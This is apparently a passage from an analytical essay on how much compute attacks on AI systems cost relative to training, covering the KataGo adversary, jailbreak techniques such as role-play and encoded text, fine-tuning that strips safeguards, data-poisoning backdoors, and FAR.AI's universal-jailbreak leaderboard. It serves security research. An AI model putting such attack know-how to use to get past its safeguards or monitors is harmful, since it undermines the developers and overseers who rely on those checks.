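The same percentage of a frontier model's training cost would be a lot of money. Developers rarely publish that cost, but there are rough estimates. Adam Gleave gave one in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He estimated that attackers who might train their own model from scratch, to get around the safeguards on open-weight models, would spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Gleave is a co-author of the KataGo attack and runs the non-profit research lab FAR.AI. He also gave figures for two smaller training runs that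 FAR.AI is planning, both close copies of Nvidia models.

| Training run | Cost | 14% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of Nemotron Nano | $100,000 | $14,000 |
| Nemotron Super, 120 billion parameters | $2 million | $280,000 |
| Low end of Gleave's range | $10 million | $1.4 million |
| Within Gleave's range | $100 million | $14 million |
| Higher in Gleave's range | $500 million | $70 million |

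A small research group could afford the attack in the first row, but only a government, a large company or a very rich criminal organization could afford the one in the last row. An attack that uses a small share of the training cost can therefore still be expensive, and the same share costs more as training runs grow.

### Ratios that measure different things

Most of the ratios measured so far are well below 14%, which could suggest a pattern. The table below compares ratios for Go, language models and text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and legitimate email. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) describes attacks on classifiers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, in which the attacker adds words or fragments to the end of a text until the classifier changes its answer. It reports that defenders had to use orders of magnitude more compute on adversarial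 training, in which a classifier trains on attacks so that it learns to resist them, than attackers used on the attack.

| Attack | Attacker's share | Share of what | What the attacker gets | Level of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic adversary against KataGo | 14% (10% by a later estimate) | All of the victim's training compute | A program that can play any number of games | 97% of games won |
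| Cyclic adversary against the Go transformer | 467% | All of the victim's training compute | A program that can play any number of games | 78% of games won |
| Added text against classifiers | Orders of magnitude below 100% | Adversarial training compute only | A wrong answer on one text | Varies with the attacker's compute |
| Gradient jailbreak of the largest Qwen2.5 model tested | 0.00000005% | Pretraining compute | One harmful answer | 50% of requests |
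| Fine-tuning for 300 steps | 0.002% | Pretraining tokens | A copy of the model without its safeguards | Safeguards consistently undone |
| Poisoning a 13-billion-parameter model | 0.00016% | Training tokens | A backdoor in one model | Trigger phrase produces gibberish |

The highest share is nearly ten billion times the lowest, and much of that gap comes from researchers counting different things. The Go figures cover finding a new attack, the jailbreak figure covers using a known attack once, and the poisoning figure covers compute that the developer supplies. It would therefore be meaningless to average these shares or use them to rank the systems by how easy they are to beat.

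Whether an attack counts as successful can also depend on the success rate required. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks on 15 models. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4, while multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time. If an attack has to work at least 5% of the time, only the multi-turn attacks succeeded against these two models. Three Amazon models, however, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message ones.

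The rules of Go determine whether an attack has won, but a jailbroken model may give a detailed answer that is wrong, and most tests don't check for this. Researchers call this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". According to The Cognitive Revolution, a group at ETH Zurich found that jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, while later work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer frontier models. If the answers are often useless, the jailbreak ratios understate the compute needed for one useful answer.

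The table supports the claim that researchers have found many attacks that use far less compute than training did. It doesn't support any typical figure, so "a small share" has to mean something different for each kind of attack.

### Which attacks get published

Researchers publish successful attacks much more often than failed ones. Suppose ten teams each attack a different system, using at most 15% as much compute as its training took. Three teams succeed and publish, and the other seven don't publish their failures. A reader would find three ratios, none above 15%, and nothing about the seven systems that weren't broken.

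However, those seven failures would be weak evidence that the systems are robust, since even the cyclic adversary might have gone unpublished with a smaller budget. The published record probably exaggerates how many systems are vulnerable. It also exaggerates how much compute it takes to beat the vulnerable ones, because each ratio is only an upper bound. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different quantities.

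Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It is superhuman by a large margin, and Go is a contest between opponents, so a program that plays well should already have learned to handle hostile moves. If even KataGo has such a flaw, they argue, a broad range of other systems probably do too.

That argument is only partly convincing because KataGo, though hard to outplay, was easy to study. Its code and networks were public, and the researchers could run as many games as they could pay for. An attacker has much less access to a closed system. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend testing the attack in other games and settings.

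KataGo's history shows that years without a known attack are weak evidence of security. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before. A system trained with a lot of compute may have no published attack only because nobody has searched for one in the right way.

### Attacks in other games

Before the KataGo study, Gleave and others had attacked simulated robots in two-player contests, including a soccer penalty shootout. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) reports that the victims trained against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps, the small steps in which the simulation advances. Converting timesteps into compute would require the size of the networks and the work done at each step. The victims were far from superhuman, and Wang and colleagues note that an adversary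 in these contests can often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. The attack shows that adversarial policies work outside Go, but it is weak evidence about the most expensive systems.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) provides a stronger case. It describes a learned attack on a proprietary replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. They estimate that at 800 visits the replica plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman. The method is close to the one Wang and colleagues used against KataGo.

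Timbers and colleagues measured exploitability, which is how well a policy does against its worst-case opponent, with no limit on the compute that opponent uses. A highly exploitable program could therefore still have a high compute ratio if its flaw took an enormous search to find. The 65% win rate shows that AlphaZero had a flaw, but not what share of its training compute was needed to exploit it. The AlphaZero result makes the KataGo attack look less like a fluke. But both victims learned through the same kind of self-play, so the two attacks are not fully independent evidence about AI in general.

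DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, in a league of agents. Some of them, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the others. The exploiters played against agents that were still learning, and their compute was part of AlphaStar's training compute, so they can't be used to calculate a compute ratio for beating AlphaStar. That would require a new attack on the finished program. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in such a population may produce more robust agents than self-play does, though it takes more compute.

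Poker may be another exception. Counterfactual regret minimization is a training method that adjusts a strategy to reduce the player's regret at not having chosen differently. In two-player poker, it approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and programs using it have beaten professional players. Wang and colleagues list it among the promising defenses, although it is hard to apply to games as large as Go. A program trained this way could use a lot of compute and still have very few weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. A system's vulnerability may therefore depend more on how it was trained than on how much compute its training used.

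### Safeguards that cost more to defeat

Gleave used to think that attackers had a large advantage, and in his 2024 talk he called the balance "very offense dominated". Making a spam classifier about a thousand times larger had cut the attack's success rate from around 90% to 10%, but he considered this an inefficient way to gain robustness. Size helped much less on some other tasks. Adversarial training worked better but needed far more compute than the attacks did.

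By 2026 he had changed his mind about one important case, telling The Cognitive Revolution that defenders with the right technology now seem to have the advantage when an attacker wants a language model to give detailed, harmful help over several turns. One reason is that developers can combine several defenses by training the model to refuse, monitoring its reasoning and answers with separate programs, and banning suspicious accounts. Another is that the attacker has a harder task than someone who alters an image to fool a classifier, because the model has to interpret a harmful request correctly and comply with it for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it.

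Gleave still thinks a persistent expert can jailbreak every frontier model, though he says it takes on the order of weeks for the best-defended ones. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight model. He is less hopeful about requests with both harmless and harmful uses, which are common in computer security, because refusing them all would hurt legitimate users.

A set of tests that FAR.AI published in July 2026 prompted the interview. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. To measure this, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced attacker designed another 500 combinations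 by hand.

Timm and colleagues tested each attack in three rounds in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack first had to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests, then on half of 24 new ones. They ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the area, and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

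| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

This test avoids much of the selection problem, because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model and published the failures along with the successes. Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. The dollar figures leave out the value of that expertise and the work of building the toolkit.

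The $14,200 figure is a statistical bound that depends more on the size of the search than on the two strongest models. The same number appears for every pairing of model and area in which the search found nothing, including biological requests to Grok 4.5. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share that works is probably below 0.3%. But the toolkit can generate more than 100 million combinations, so even 300,000 working attacks would be consistent with the result.

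The hundredfold gap also depends on how the costs are calculated. The $58 for Grok is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, while the $14,200 comes from modeling an attacker who screens each candidate on a few requests and then confirms the promising ones. When both costs are calculated the second way, Grok's median across the five areas is $164, and the gap is at least 87-fold. If the attacker skips the screening, Grok's median rises to $925 and the gap shrinks to 15-fold. The order of the AI models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

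There are other reasons to be cautious about the two zeros. All the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would change the wording after each refusal. Timm and colleagues left out such adaptive attacks because they cost more, but noted that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have already been familiar with FAR.AI's methods. FAR.AI found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Opus 4 and worked with both companies to mitigate them, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). The companies' later models might therefore do better against this toolkit than against an unfamiliar one.

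Still, other evidence suggests that some safeguards have improved a great deal. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose 42-fold within six months, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, although the institute still broke every system it tested. If a developer had used five times as much training compute for the later model, the ratio of the attacker's effort to training compute would have risen about eightfold. By contrast, when the attacker's effort stays constant, that ratio falls as models grow.

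Greater capability doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Davies found only a weak correlation between a model's scores on capability benchmarks and its resistance to jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. Similarly, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. Gleave thinks developers worked on biological threats first and have had more time to refine those safeguards. Training compute doesn't easily explain such differences, since all five areas share the same pretraining run.

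### Low shares and high prices

A universal jailbreak is the closest thing in language models to the KataGo adversary, because the attacker finds it once and can then use it on many requests. The cost of finding one, as a share of training cost, is therefore a fairer comparison with the 14% than the cost of a single harmful answer. For a model that cost $100 million to train, $58 is 0.00006% of the training cost and $14,200 is 0.014%. The four models' training costs are not public, but the share is very small for any figure in Gleave's range.

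For a model that cost $100 million to train, an attack at 14% of that cost would take $14 million. FAR.AI's bound is about a thousandth of that amount, so the failure to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that they are harder to beat than KataGo relative to training cost. Ten weeks of an expert's time, at an assumed $10,000 a week, would cost $100,000, or 0.1% of the training cost. The safeguards could therefore make a jailbreak more than a thousand times as expensive as it is for Grok and still leave the attack's cost far below 14% of the training cost.

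Gleave's optimism is compatible with the claim that attacks cost a small share of training. A $100,000 attack is out of reach for many people who would pay $58, even though both amounts are negligible next to the developer's budget. The absolute price matters more for preventing misuse, and on that measure the evidence counts against the idea that expensive systems are generally cheap to beat, because the price depends heavily on which system the attacker chooses.

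An attacker may also have to pay more than once. Gleave compares jailbreaks to undisclosed software vulnerabilities, which lose their value once the defender notices and fixes them. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but developers can retrain a separate monitor cheaply. If a jailbreak cost $100,000 to find and lasted a month on average, keeping access for a year would cost about $1.2 million. Wang and colleagues didn't face this repeated cost because they attacked frozen KataGo networks, and a ratio measured against a frozen victim leaves it out.

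### What would confirm or refute the claim

The claim that expensive systems can generally be attacked cheaply is too vague to test without specific numbers. One possible version is that, for most systems that cost over $10 million to train, an attacker without access to the weights can spend less than 1% of the training cost to find a reusable attack that works at least half the time.

To confirm that systems trained with large amounts of compute can generally be attacked with very little, researchers would have to choose a varied set of systems before attacking any of them, including language models, game players and systems that control machines. They would also need to count the compute used in failed searches and publish every result. They would have strong support for the claim if they found attacks using less than 1% of the target's training compute against most of the systems, and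 could still find such attacks after the developers had responded. More successes against KataGo or single-use jailbreaks of small models would add little evidence.

The best evidence against a general pattern would be repeated failures by skilled, independent teams that used adaptive attacks and spent more than 1% of each target's training cost. For a $100 million model, that means a search costing over $1 million, about 70 times FAR.AI's bound. A few robust systems wouldn't refute a claim about most systems, but they could narrow it. For example, if all the robust systems had been trained against exploiters or had several layers of monitoring, the pattern would apply only to systems without those defenses.

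Using smaller models would make the test much more affordable. At Gleave's figure of $100,000 for a near-copy of Nemotron Nano, a search costing 1% of training would cost $1,000, and one matching KataGo's 14% would cost $14,000. A laboratory could train models of several sizes with the same safeguards and spend the same percentage of each model's training cost on attacking it. If the attacks succeeded at every size, that would be a reason to expect them to succeed against frontier models too. If they began to fail on the larger models, that would be evidence that the claim is false for the expensive systems it is meant to describe.
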